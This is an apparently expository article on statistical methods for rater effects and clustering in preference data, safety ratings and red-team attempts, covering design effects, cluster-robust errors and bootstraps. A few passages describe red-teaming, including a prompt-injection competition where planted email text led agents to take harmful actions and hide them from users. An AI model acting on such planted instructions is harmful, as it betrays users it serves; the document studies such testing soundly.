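# Individual rater effects and clustering in preference data and red-team findings

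## Why judgements by the same person are not independent

Human feedback means people's judgements of what a language model writes or does. Developers use it to train models and to measure how safe they are. A feedback dataset may contain hundreds of thousands of judgements from only a few hundred people, each with their own habits. One person scores harshly, another prefers long answers, and another tries the same trick on every model. Two judgements by the same person therefore tend to be more alike than two by different people. Statisticians call a group of related observations like this a cluster.

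Clustering matters because the usual formulas for a margin of error assume that observations are independent. A thousand ratings from ten people carry less information about how the public would rate a model than a thousand ratings from a thousand people, and a formula that ignores this gives too narrow a margin. Examiners encountered this problem long ago when marking essays. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, argue that AI developers rarely treat human data as measurements with systematic error, although they use such data at several stages, from fine-tuning to scoring finished models. A rater is a person who judges model outputs, and a rater effect is any systematic difference between one rater's judgements and other raters' judgements of the same material.

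### Three kinds of feedback

A pairwise preference starts with a prompt and two candidate responses, and a rater picks the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with 21 language models. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma"; GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a current source, and the rater preferred GPT-4's answer. Developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, which gives every response a score r. Under the standard Bradley-Terry model, the chance that a rater prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

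P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead raises that chance to 73%. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, with every comparison counting equally. The formula has no term for the person who chose, so it treats two thousand choices by one rater the same as one choice each by two thousand raters. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

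In safety rating, a rater reads one prompt or response at a time and flags it as unsafe or gives it a number. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) analysed two datasets, including PluriHarms, in which people rated the harm of prompts on a 100-point scale. Evaluators can average an item's ratings or take the majority view of whether it is harmful. When the items are a model's responses, the share that raters call harmful becomes the model's safety score.

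The third kind of data comes from red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its failures. For *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a public competition against 13 models. A participant saw a half-finished task, such as an assistant checking a user's email, and wrote text to plant in one of the emails. Each try against one model counted as an attempt. After seeing the model's reaction, the participant could submit the attack for judging. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the model had carried out the harmful action, and a second automated judge scored whether its final answer concealed the attack from the user. Each model's attack success rate was the number of successes divided by the number of attempts, and it ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

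One person's attempts can be very similar to each other. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes how some crowdworkers in Anthropic's 2022 campaign reused a template that asked for an insulting term for X starting with the letter Y. They could produce a new attempt in seconds by changing X and Y, and they earned more by completing more tasks. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) covers a later public exercise that enrolled 457 people to draw as many violations as possible from three models. That goal gave participants good reason to repeat whatever worked.

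An attempt is also less standardized than a comparison or a rating. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 of them manual. Some instructions told testers only to make the AI behave badly, while others named a single risk area. Time limits ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks. Everyone in an exercise works under the same instructions, so attempts are grouped by exercise as well as by person.

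### Two counts for every dataset

The table shows the number of judgements and the number of people in each dataset. The preference data come from Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the summary ratings from Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, and the attacks from Dziemian and colleagues. The averages are the number of judgements divided by the number of people.

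| Dataset | Unit | Judgements or attempts | People | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH (Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data) | comparison | 169,352 | 115 | 1,473 |
| PRISM | comparison | 27,172 | 1,500 | 18 |
| Community Alignment | comparison | 233,319 | 3,603 | 65 |
| OpenAI summaries | rating | 6,312 | 15 | 421 |
| Prompt-injection competition | attempt | 271,588 | 464 | 585 |

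HH has six times as many comparisons as PRISM but a thirteenth as many people, so it is larger for studying responses but smaller for studying the public. The average number of comparisons per person also doesn't show how unevenly people contribute. Zhang and colleagues list the median workload per person in HH as unknown, and in the competition a few skilled participants had a large effect on the results.

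Many papers don't report how many raters they used. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, read 284 computational-linguistics papers in which people evaluated long generated texts, and found that 15% omitted the number of samples and 23% the number of raters. Among papers that gave the figures, the medians were 170 samples and three raters. None chose its sample size with a power analysis, a calculation of how much data a study needs. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, audited 2,667 annotation tasks with the help of a language model and found the total number of items in 86.0% of them. They recommend that authors always report the number of raters and the number of raters per item along with the total number of items. Both reviews cover language research in general, so the rates for safety data could differ.

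### How raters differ

Severity is a rater's tendency to score everything lower than other raters do, or to flag more of it as unsafe. If a harsh rater scores one of two equally good models and a lenient rater scores the other, the first model will look worse. In harm labelling, severe raters have a low threshold for flagging. *Rating the Raters* (2026) places nine language models on a scale calibrated to human labels of hate speech, and all nine flagged comments more readily than the median person. Training can greatly reduce differences in severity. In one set of essays in *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), two trained human markers differed by about 1% of the score range, compared with 15–33% for a panel of language models.

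Two raters can give the same average score and still differ in scale use. One might score three responses 1, 4 and 7, while the other scores them 3, 4 and 5. The order and the mean are identical, but the second rater's scores make the responses look much closer in quality. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the habit of staying near the middle of the scale "centrality".

Taste is the weight a rater gives to some feature of a response, such as its length or its caution. Zhang and colleagues imagine a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that affirms the user's faith, and others a secular one. Part of what looks like taste may come from the wording of the task. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Taste matters especially for pairwise data because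 rewarding length can change which response a rater picks, whereas taking one point off every response does not.

A rater may also judge the same prompt differently at different times, for example scoring it 40 out of 100 for harm on Monday and 70 on Thursday. Ghafouri and colleagues trace the concern to Philip Converse's 1964 work on public opinion, which found that people's answers to some political questions correlated only weakly from one interview to the next. This inconsistency adds noise, and a researcher can distinguish it from a stable taste only by asking the same person about the same item again.

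### Splitting a small table by hand

Three invented raters score the same four responses from 1 to 7.

| Rater | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 | Rater's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Ben | 6 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Cho | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Response's mean | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

Every score is the sum of the overall mean, which is 4, an effect of the response, an effect of the rater, and a remainder. Response 4 averages 2 below the overall mean, and Ben's average score equals the overall mean, so we would expect Ben to give response 4 a 2. He gives it a 3, so the remainder is +1.

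Next, we square the effects and add them up over the twelve cells. The response effects are +2, +1, −1 and −2, and each applies to three raters, which gives 3 × (4 + 1 + 1 + 4) = 30. The rater effects are +1, 0 and −1, and each applies to four responses, which gives 4 × (1 + 0 + 1) = 8. The squared remainders add up to 6. The three sums add up to 44, the total of the squared distances from 4. Dividing each of the three by its degrees of freedom, the number of effects that can vary freely, gives mean squares of 10, 4 and 1.

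Even if all three raters were equally severe, the remainders would make their means differ slightly, so we subtract the remainder's mean square from the other two. The variance components are then (4 − 1) / 4 = 0.75 for raters and (10 − 1) / 3 = 3 for responses.

| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | Variance component | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 30 | 3 | 10 | 3.00 | 63% |
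| Raters | 8 | 2 | 4 | 0.75 | 16% |
| Remainder | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1.00 | 21% |

The share of the variance that lies between clusters is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. With raters as the clusters, it is 0.75 / 4.75 = 0.16, which is also the expected correlation between two scores that the same rater gives to different responses. Because of this correlation, the scores are not independent. If Cho has scored three responses low, the fourth score is a little more likely than chance to be low too.

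Many papers measure reliability with an ICC that treats the items as clusters. *Metric Match* (2026), for example, uses a version that describes the average of a fixed panel's scores. This version excludes differences in severity, so on the toy table it equals (10 − 1) / 10 = 0.90. The same twelve numbers can give an ICC of 0.16 or 0.90, so a reader has to check what the clusters are before comparing two published values.

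The remainder mixes several sources of variation. Ben ranks response 4 above response 3, unlike the other two raters, and with one score per cell nobody can tell whether this reflects his taste or a mistake. Richer designs separate more of these sources. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three raters judged emojis that several language models had chosen for the same sentences. Among the random sources of variation, the rater accounted for 29.1%, the pairing of rater with item for 22.9%, and the item alone for 7.3%. The choice of language model, which the benchmark was meant to measure, accounted for 0.7% of the total sum of squares. Claude-3-Haiku ranked anywhere from first to last depending on which rater was left out. Three raters are too few to estimate precisely how much raters vary in general.

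### Crossed and nested designs

The toy table is a crossed design, in which every rater scored every response. In a nested design, only one rater scores each response. Suppose Ana had scored only responses 1 and 2, giving each a 7, and Cho had scored only responses 3 and 4, giving them a 3 and a 1. Their means would differ by 5 points. The full table shows that 3 of those points come from the responses and 2 from the raters, but these four scores alone would fit any other split equally well. HH and PRISM are nested in this way, with one rater per prompt. Most practical designs fall in between, with some shared items and many that only one person sees.

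### Fixed effects, random effects and partial pooling

An analyst can model Ana, Ben and Cho with fixed or random effects. Fixed effects are separate coefficients for each rater, here +1, 0 and −1, with no assumption about how they are distributed. They suit questions about these three people. With random effects, the analyst treats the three as draws from a wider population of raters and estimates that population's variance, here 0.75. Anyone who wants to know how a result might change with a new panel needs that variance. Estimating it requires a fair number of raters and the assumption that they resemble a random draw. Three raters are too few. The rater mean square is four times the remainder's, but the conventional 5% test requires a ratio of 5.14 at this size, so the analyst cannot even rule out that all three are equally severe. A multilevel model, a regression that estimates variation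 between and within clusters together, does the same calculation for larger, less complete tables.

Random effects also change the estimate for each person. Ana's +1 rests on four scores and is probably part luck, so the model pulls it toward the average. This is partial pooling, and the fraction that survives is

rater variance / (rater variance + remainder variance / number of scores)

For Ana that is 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25) = 0.75, and the estimate becomes +0.75. With a single score on a response of known quality, the estimate would keep 43% of the deviation, and with forty scores it would keep 97%.

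In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) estimated a reliability score, without pooling, for each of the 227 raters in MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 compared pairs. The mean was 0.646, with a tail of raters below 0.4. Most of the raters in that tail had labelled too few pairs for a stable estimate. Partial pooling would have moved their scores toward the mean instead of marking them as bad raters.

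### What the data must contain

All of this requires an identifier that links all of one person's judgements and stays the same across sessions and tasks, though it need not reveal who the person is. MultiPref has such identifiers, but HelpSteer2, another public preference dataset, does not, and Huang and colleagues note that many open datasets release none. For HelpSteer2 they used each label's position in the record as a stand-in, which gave six "annotators" with reliabilities from 0.479 to 0.699. The spread suggests that the positions differ systematically, but it does not show how much people differ, because one position may hold labels from many people.

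The second requirement is overlap between raters. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest three to five raters per item, but add that having several raters per item is not enough if one group scores a set of items that nobody else sees, because the two parts of the data then have no common scale. The links between raters can be indirect. In the OpenAI summary data, many summaries had a single rater, but most raters scored all 19 summaries of an article, and enough articles and summaries had several raters to connect the whole dataset. Community Alignment includes 2,582 prompts that at least ten people judged.

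In red-team data, overlap means that several people attack the same model in the same scenario. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, most models had between 130 and 160 different attackers. But participants chose their own targets and could reuse what had worked elsewhere, so differences in skill are harder to separate from differences between models than if the organisers had assigned the targets.

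## How clustering shrinks the effective sample size

Researchers usually want to know the average judgement of a whole population of raters, and they estimate it from the raters they hired. The variance of that estimate measures how much it would move if someone repeated the study with new raters. For N independent judgements, the variance is V/N, where V is the variance of a single judgement. When each rater gives many judgements, the variance is larger than V/N.

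### Deriving the design effect

Suppose k raters give m judgements each, so that N = k × m. Two judgements by the same rater have a correlation equal to the ICC, and judgements by different raters are uncorrelated. The variance of a sum equals the variances of its parts plus the covariance of every ordered pair. The N variances add up to N × V. Each judgement also has m − 1 partners from the same rater, and each of these pairs adds ICC × V. Dividing the total by N² turns the sum into a mean:

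Var(mean) = (V / N) × (1 + (m − 1) × ICC)

The factor on the right is the design effect, and dividing N by it gives the effective sample size. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the design effect to the survey statistician Leslie Kish in 1965 and applies it to language models that classify texts, where one person may have written several of the texts.

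If 40 raters each give 250 judgements and the assumed ICC is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 249 × 0.05 = 13.45, so the 10,000 judgements give about the same precision as 743 independent ones. If half the judgements flag a response as unsafe, the 95% margin of error is 3.6 percentage points, compared with 1.0 under the usual formula, which assumes independence.

An ICC as small as 0.05 shrinks the effective sample size so much because each rater's 250 judgements form 31,125 pairs, and the two judgements in each pair are slightly correlated. The table shows the same calculation for other values.

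| ICC | Design effect | Effective sample size | Limit with unlimited judgements from the same 40 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 10,000 | none |
| 0.01 | 3.49 | 2,865 | 4,000 |
| 0.05 | 13.45 | 743 | 800 |
| 0.10 | 25.90 | 386 | 400 |
| 0.20 | 50.80 | 197 | 200 |

### The ceiling

As m grows, the total number of judgements and the design effect grow almost in proportion, so the effective sample size approaches k / ICC. For the 40 raters, that limit is 800. Their effective sample size is 580 at 50 judgements each, and quadrupling the number from 250 to 1,000 each raises it only from 743 to 785. Spreading the original 10,000 judgements over 80 people instead would give an effective sample size of 1,389.

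The ceiling applies only to conclusions about a wider population. If the goal is to learn what these 40 people think, collecting more of their judgements can keep improving precision.

Medical researchers meet the same limit when they assign whole clinics or villages to a treatment. In *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials*, Hemming, Girling and colleagues (2011) give a quick check that a study is feasible, which is that the number of clusters must exceed the required number of independent observations times the ICC. They apply it to a planned trial of breastfeeding support with 20 midwifery teams in each arm. Detecting a rise from 40% to 50% with 80% probability would take 385 independent women per arm. At an ICC of 0.005, 22 women per team would be enough. At 0.07, each arm would need 27 teams, so 20 would be too few no matter how many women each team included.

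A margin of 3 percentage points around a share near 50% requires about 1,067 independent judgements. With an ICC of 0.05, reaching that precision takes at least 54 raters, however many judgements each one gives.

### Unequal workloads

Real raters rarely do equal amounts of work, and in red-team campaigns a few people may make most of the attempts. If rater i gives nᵢ judgements, the number of same-rater pairs depends on the squares of the workloads. The design effect keeps its form, but m becomes

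m* = (n₁² + n₂² + … + nₖ²) / N

The quantity m* is the expected workload of the person who made a randomly chosen judgement. It is always at least as large as the mean workload per person. For example, *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) analyses a collection of 946 documents with a mean length of 14.84 sentences, but a randomly chosen sentence comes from a document that is, on average, 26.37 sentences long.

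Suppose four of the 40 raters give 1,600 judgements each and the other 36 give 100 each. The total is still 10,000 and the mean workload is still 250, but m* is 1,060. The design effect rises to 53.95, and the effective sample size falls from 743 to 185. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* calls the mean cluster size a reasonable approximation when sizes differ, but using the mean here would overstate the effective sample size fourfold. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, recommend a correction once the standard deviation of cluster sizes exceeds 23% of their mean, and in this example it is 180%.

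An analyst can recover much of the loss by giving the busiest raters less weight per judgement. With the most efficient weights, the same data are worth about 684 independent judgements. Both figures assume that workload is unrelated to how raters judge. If the four busiest raters are also the most lenient, the weighted and unweighted means estimate different quantities, and the analyst has to decide which one matters.

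### Results with no failures

The design effect describes the variance of an average, so it is a poor guide when a safety test finds no failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) discusses this problem for test prompts that come in families, such as paraphrases of one template. With 25 prompts per family and an ICC of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 100 prompts are worth about 29 independent prompts.

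A model that fails on 1% of prompts has a 37% chance of passing all 100 prompts in a test if the prompts are independent. Using the effective sample size of 29 instead raises the chance to 75%, but the paper warns that this is only a rough approximation. It recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each family of prompts has its own failure rate drawn from a common distribution. For four families of 25 prompts, that model gives 61%. By either calculation, a test with no failures is weaker evidence of safety than the number of prompts suggests. The same reasoning applies when the clusters are red-teamers who each repeat one kind of attack.

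### When many raters judge the same items

So far, every item has had a single rater. In a crossed design, two judgements can also be alike because they concern the same item. Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, gives the variance of a mean for this case, with any pattern of missing cells:

Var(mean) = (m_R × rater variance + m_I × item variance + remainder variance) / N

Here m_R is the m* of the raters, and m_I is the same quantity for items, calculated from the number of judgements each item received. In the toy table of Ana, Ben and Cho, m_R is 4 and m_I is 3. With the earlier variance components, the variance of the overall mean is (4 × 0.75 + 3 × 3 + 1) / 12 = 1.08. Treating the twelve scores as independent would give 0.40. Most of the uncertainty comes from having only four responses, and adding raters would not reduce that part.

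Overlap between raters therefore reduces the effective sample size. Suppose items account for 30% of the variance, raters for 5% and the remainder for 65%. If 40 raters judge 250 different items each, the effective sample size is 743, as before. If all 40 judge the same 250 items, it falls to 398, because the study now covers 250 items instead of 10,000. The second design lets evaluators separate rater severity from item difficulty, but it gives a less precise average over all possible items. An evaluator who cares only about those 250 items can drop the item term from the calculation.

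For the Netflix data, which contains about 100 million film ratings, Owen calculates a multiplier of 646 for raters and about 56,200 for films. He also warns that a single pooled rater variance understates the uncertainty if the busiest raters vary more than the others.

### Comparing two systems with the same raters

Evaluators often care less about a system's average score than about whether it beats another system. If the same people judge both, a harsh rater lowers both averages by the same amount, and severity cancels from the difference. What remains is the interaction of rater and system, meaning the extent to which a rater favours one system more than other raters do. With k raters who each give m judgements per system, the variance of the difference is

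2 × (interaction variance / k + remainder variance / (k × m))

If different panels of k raters judge the two systems, the severity variance joins the interaction variance in the first term.

Suppose the ICC of 0.05 consists of 0.04 for severity and 0.01 for the interaction. If 20 raters each give 250 judgements of system A and another 20 do the same for system B, the design effect for the difference is 13.45. If all 40 raters instead give 125 judgements of each system, it is 2.2. The total number of judgements is the same, but the standard error, the square root of the variance, falls by 60%. Rutterford and colleagues describe the medical equivalent, a cross-over trial in which each cluster receives both treatments in turn.

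Some of the rater effect remains in this design. More judgements from the same people cannot reduce the interaction term, which may be large when the systems differ in a feature that some raters like more than others. If one system writes much longer answers, raters who like length will favour it every time. Differences in scale use also do not cancel, because they change the size of the gap each rater records.

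### Cluster-robust standard errors

These formulas require variance components, which analysts may not have. A cluster-robust standard error comes directly from the data. For a mean, the analyst subtracts the overall mean from every judgement, adds up the deviations for each rater, squares each rater's total, and adds the squares:

Var(mean) = k / (k − 1) × (sum of the squared rater totals) / N²

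If a rater's four deviations are all +1, their sum is 4, which is squared, so the rater contributes 16. Four independent deviations of that size would contribute 4 in total. A rater with deviations of +1, −1, +1 and −1 contributes nothing, because they sum to zero. The method accounts for any pattern of correlation among a rater's judgements, but it assumes that different raters' judgements are independent. It also applies to regression coefficients. A two-way version handles crossed data by adding the variances from clustering by rater and by item, then subtracting the part counted in both.

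Giving each rater a separate coefficient does not replace this correction. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) show that these coefficients, called fixed effects, remove all the correlation within a cluster only if the shared influence affects every observation in it equally. A fixed effect can remove Cho's severity, but a preference for long answers raises some of a rater's scores and lowers others, so those scores stay correlated. *Cluster-Robust Inference* therefore recommends using fixed effects and cluster-robust errors together.

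### The cluster bootstrap

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing many new samples from the data and recalculating the result each time. The ordinary version draws single judgements, which treats judgements by the same person as unrelated. The cluster bootstrap draws whole raters with replacement, so one sample might include all of Ana's judgements twice, Ben's once and Cho's not at all. The spread of the recalculated results then reflects differences between raters.

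For crossed data, Owen's pigeonhole bootstrap resamples raters and items separately and keeps the judgements that the sampled raters made on the sampled items. Peter McCullagh had proved in 2000 that no resampling method from a very broad class gives exactly the right variance for such data, but Owen shows that this one overestimates it only slightly. In the example of 40 raters who all judge the same 250 items, it would overestimate the variance by about 8%, while the ordinary bootstrap would underestimate it by a factor of 25.

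Owen and Eckles (2011), in *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order*, extend the approach to three or more factors, such as rater, prompt and model. They give each rater and item a random weight instead of drawing them, then weight each observation by the product of the weights that apply to it. This is easier to run on very large datasets. With two factors, it can overstate the variance up to threefold if the remainder dominates, but the ordinary bootstrap can be wrong by much more.

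### Why few raters make both methods unreliable

The cluster bootstrap and the cluster-robust formula both use the raters in the data to estimate how much raters vary. With three raters, the bootstrap can draw only ten different combinations, and its variance estimate is on average a third too small when workloads are equal. The cluster-robust formula corrects for that average error, but its estimate uses only three squared totals and may be far off in either direction.

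MacKinnon and colleagues reject the common rule that 50 clusters are enough. Twenty can be fairly reliable in very favourable cases and 200 are too few in unfavourable ones, depending mostly on how unequal the clusters are. They cite simulations in which one cluster held half of the observations. With 201 clusters, a test that should find a nonexistent effect 5% of the time found one almost 50% of the time, and adding clusters had raised that error rate. A rater who did half the work pulls the overall mean toward their own scores, so that rater's deviations from the mean look too small. The cluster bootstrap also works poorly with such a rater, because some samples omit them and others include them several times.

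Standard errors can also be too small when only a few raters work under some condition, such as new guidelines. With just one such rater, the standard error for the effect of the guidelines can be too small by a factor of five or more, even if hundreds of raters used the old guidelines.

One remedy is the cluster jackknife, which leaves out one rater at a time and measures how much the result changes. *Improved Inference for CSDID Using the Cluster Jackknife* (2026) tested it in simulations of before-and-after comparisons in economics. The jackknife standard errors were always much better than those in common use, but they could still produce too many false positives when few clusters received the treatment. The method also shows how much the result depends on any one rater, as it did in the emoji study.

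MacKinnon and colleagues also recommend the wild cluster bootstrap, which keeps every rater in the sample and, for each rater, randomly flips the signs of either all the residuals or none. *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023) develops several improved versions. These methods are for linear regression, but the Bradley-Terry model is a form of logistic regression. MacKinnon and colleagues found very little research on how cluster-robust tests perform in small samples with logistic regression, and they suspected that the tests do worse than with linear regression.

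### Raters who share a vendor

Raters may also resemble each other. AI companies often hire them through outside vendors, and people at one vendor may share training, managers and pay rules. The data then have two levels of clustering, with judgements inside raters and raters inside vendors. For m judgements per rater and r raters per vendor, Rutterford and colleagues give the design effect

1 + (m − 1) × ICC₁ + m × (r − 1) × ICC₂

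ICC₁ is the correlation between two judgements by one rater, and ICC₂ is the correlation between judgements by two raters at the same vendor. Suppose the 40 raters work for four vendors, ten at each, with an ICC₁ of 0.05 and an ICC₂ of 0.01. Accounting for the correlation within vendors raises the design effect from 13.45 to 35.95 and reduces the effective sample size from 743 to 278. Even with unlimited raters, four vendors could provide at most 4 / 0.01 = 400 effective observations.

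*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) illustrates how severe this could be with a hypothetical 1,000 workers in five clusters of 200. Each worker gives one judgement, and the ICC between workers in a cluster is 0.1. The design effect is 20.9, which leaves an effective sample size of about 48. With five clusters, the effective sample size cannot exceed 50, so extra judgements from each worker would hardly help. But the ICC is an assumption, which the paper supports with surveys from other fields. According to the paper, nobody has directly measured it among people who provide preference data for language models. At an ICC of 0.01, the same workforce would give an effective sample size of about 334.

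If raters at the same vendor agree for shared reasons, clustering only by rater gives standard errors that are too small. Clustering by vendor accounts for that agreement but leaves perhaps four or five clusters, too few for the method to be reliable. MacKinnon and colleagues describe a cautious rule of calculating the standard error at each level and reporting the largest. This guards against false confidence better than always choosing the broadest level, but it may make intervals wider than necessary.

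### Loss of precision and shared bias

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk are mainly concerned with a different problem. They hypothesize that stressful or distressing work can shift what raters prefer, for example toward responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation. Workers might carry over strain from labelling harmful content, or meet distressing prompts during the preference task itself. Most of the evidence on strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and they have no direct evidence that strain changed preference labels.

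If a fraction f of judgements come from raters in such a state, and the state raises the chance of choosing a certain response by δ, then the overall share choosing it rises by f × δ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, a true 50% becomes 53%. This shift is the same whatever the ICC, though correlation between raters makes the 53% harder to measure precisely.

More data can make the conclusion worse. With an effective sample size of 743, the 95% interval around 53% runs from about 49% to 57% and includes the true value. With 10,000 independent judgements, it runs from 52% to 54% and excludes it. A reward model that fits the shifted preferences exactly would give the favoured response an extra 0.12 points, and training the language model against that reward can enlarge the effect. In the paper's idealised formula, training multiplies the odds of the favoured response by exp(0.12 / λ), where λ is the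 strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. With λ at 0.1, the odds would more than triple.

Hiring more vendors helps if each vendor's raters lean in a different direction, because the leanings tend to cancel as the number of vendors grows. If all vendors impose similar conditions, their raters may lean the same way, and researchers won't detect this by adding vendors or improving the standard error. One suggested test is to look for preferences that drift during a session, or that change for many raters at once after a change in policy. Preferences that stay stable after allowing for the topic and the model version would count against the hypothesis that working conditions shift them. These tests need timestamps, which datasets often include, and rater identifiers, which they include less reliably. Records of what each rater had seen beforehand are usually unavailable.

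## Theory of rater effects in pairwise comparisons

A harsh rater lowers the average of a set of ratings, but harshness doesn't affect a choice between two responses because it applies equally to both. Other differences between raters still influence the choice, and their effect on a reward model depends on what the raters disagree about.

### Splitting a rater's score

Suppose rater j privately scores response A as follows:

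score = aⱼ × r(A) + cⱼ + tⱼ × f(A)

Here r(A) is the shared reward, the quality that all raters respond to. The multiplier aⱼ is the rater's scale, and cⱼ is the rater's severity. The term f(A) is a feature of the response, such as its length, and tⱼ is the rater's taste for it. If there are several features, the rater has a separate taste for each. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) uses the first two terms to convert a reward model's output into each person's 0–100 ratings.

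The difference between the scores of two responses is

aⱼ × (r(A) − r(B)) + tⱼ × (f(A) − f(B))

A rater's severity cancels out of a pairwise comparison because it adds the same amount to both scores. Suppose a rater has a scale of 1.5, a severity of −2 and a taste of −0.5 per unit of length. If response A has a reward of 3 and a length of 2, and response B has a reward of 2 and a length of 1, the rater scores them 1.5 and 0.5, a difference of 1. With a severity of +2, the scores would be 5.5 and 4.5, and the difference would still be 1.

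Some raters also tend to pick whichever response comes first, or whichever comes last. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) notes that survey researchers have long documented this habit in people, and finds something similar in language models. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, describes how models of sports results add a term for home advantage, and a term for position can enter a choice between responses in the same way. If A appears first, the log-odds of choosing A, meaning the logarithm of the chance of A divided by the chance of B, are

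pⱼ + aⱼ × reward gap + tⱼ × feature gap

where pⱼ is the position habit. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which every rater has a scale of 1, no position habit and no taste of their own.

Pairwise comparisons cancel out a rater's overall leniency or severity, but they also remove information about how good the options are in absolute terms. Cattelan points out that two people can make the same choices even if one likes all the options and the other dislikes them all. A safety team that collects only pairwise comparisons learns which response is less harmful, but not whether either is acceptable. For the same reason, an analyst can put two sets of comparisons on a common scale only if the sets share an item or the analyst makes further assumptions.

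### What a rater fixed effect can remove

In a regression on ratings, a separate coefficient for each rater removes the effect of that rater's severity. In a Bradley-Terry model, a coefficient added to both options' scores cancels, so the data cannot determine its value. A rater's age also cancels unless it changes how much the rater likes one option relative to another. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) therefore gives each language model its own adjustment for the rater's age, ethnic and political groups.

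The analyst can instead add the coefficient to the log-odds of choosing the first response, where it measures a tendency to favor one position. This fixed effect can be estimated only if the data record the order in which the responses appeared. A file that lists only a "chosen" and a "rejected" response lacks that record. If the analyst treated the chosen response as the first, the first response would win every comparison and the estimated coefficient would grow without limit.

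Randomising the order prevents position habit from favouring any particular response, but the habit still shrinks the estimated reward gap. With a true gap of 1 and a position habit of 1, the rater picks the better response 88% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. The average is 69%, which corresponds to a gap of 0.80 under the Bradley-Terry model.

A fixed effect for each rater cannot remove the effect of taste, such as a preference for longer responses. A rater with that preference leans toward the first response when it is longer and toward the second when that one is longer. Over many pairs in random order these leanings cancel, so the rater's coefficient is near zero however strong the preference. Capturing it requires a rater-specific slope, which is a coefficient on the difference in length that varies from rater to rater.

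*What Wins a Vote?* (2026) adds differences in length and formatting to a Bradley-Terry ranking of language models, with one slope per feature shared by all voters. This adjusts for the voters' average taste but not for how each voter differs from it. Without these terms, the average taste becomes part of the shared reward, because a liking for length that everyone shares is indistinguishable from quality.

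| Rater effect | In a single rating | In a pairwise choice | Term needed to model it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | shifts every score | cancels | none |
| Position habit | absent | favours the first or second response | rater fixed effect, with order recorded |
| Scale | stretches or compresses scores | multiplies the reward gap | rater-specific multiplier |
| Taste | depends on the response's features | depends on the difference in features | rater-specific slope for each feature |

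### Scale as consistency

Scale means something slightly different in choices than in ratings. Two raters who rank the responses the same way would make the same choices even if one uses more of the rating scale. Spreading scores more widely changes a choice only if it increases the gap between responses relative to the rater's random error. The scale in the choice formula is this ratio, so it describes how reliably a rater picks the response with the higher reward.

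Researchers often call how reliably a rater picks the better option "rationality" and write it as β. When β = 0, the rater is equally likely to pick either option. Liu and colleagues describe models in which each rater has one fixed β, and others in which it varies with the type of prompt or the rater's background. The word "rationality" can mislead, because a low β may reflect haste, poor eyesight or a badly worded task.

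Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, measured β directly in an existing dataset where the right answer was known. Twenty-five people made 31,854 choices about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. Their β values ranged from 0.45 to 2.70, which imply choosing correctly 61% and 94% of the time for a gap of one step. The task was perceptual, so the range may differ for people comparing chatbot responses.

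With preference data, the true gap in reward between two responses is unknown. A rater who splits 55 to 45 may be careless or may have received close pairs, because the choice depends only on the product of the rater's scale and the gap. Analysts can separate the two by comparing raters on the same pairs or by assuming one reward function for everyone. Even then, they can measure only relative scales, because doubling every reward and halving every scale leaves all the choices unchanged. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) models clinicians' judgements with an offset and a slope for each person, and limits both so that an extreme value cannot account for contradictory answers.

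### Pooling shrinks reward gaps

A standard reward model fits one gap to all raters' choices, even when their gaps differ. Suppose two raters agree that A is better, but the gap is 3 for one and 0.5 for the other. They choose A with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.62. If they contribute equally, the pooled probability is 0.79, which implies a gap of 1.31, below their average gap of 1.75.

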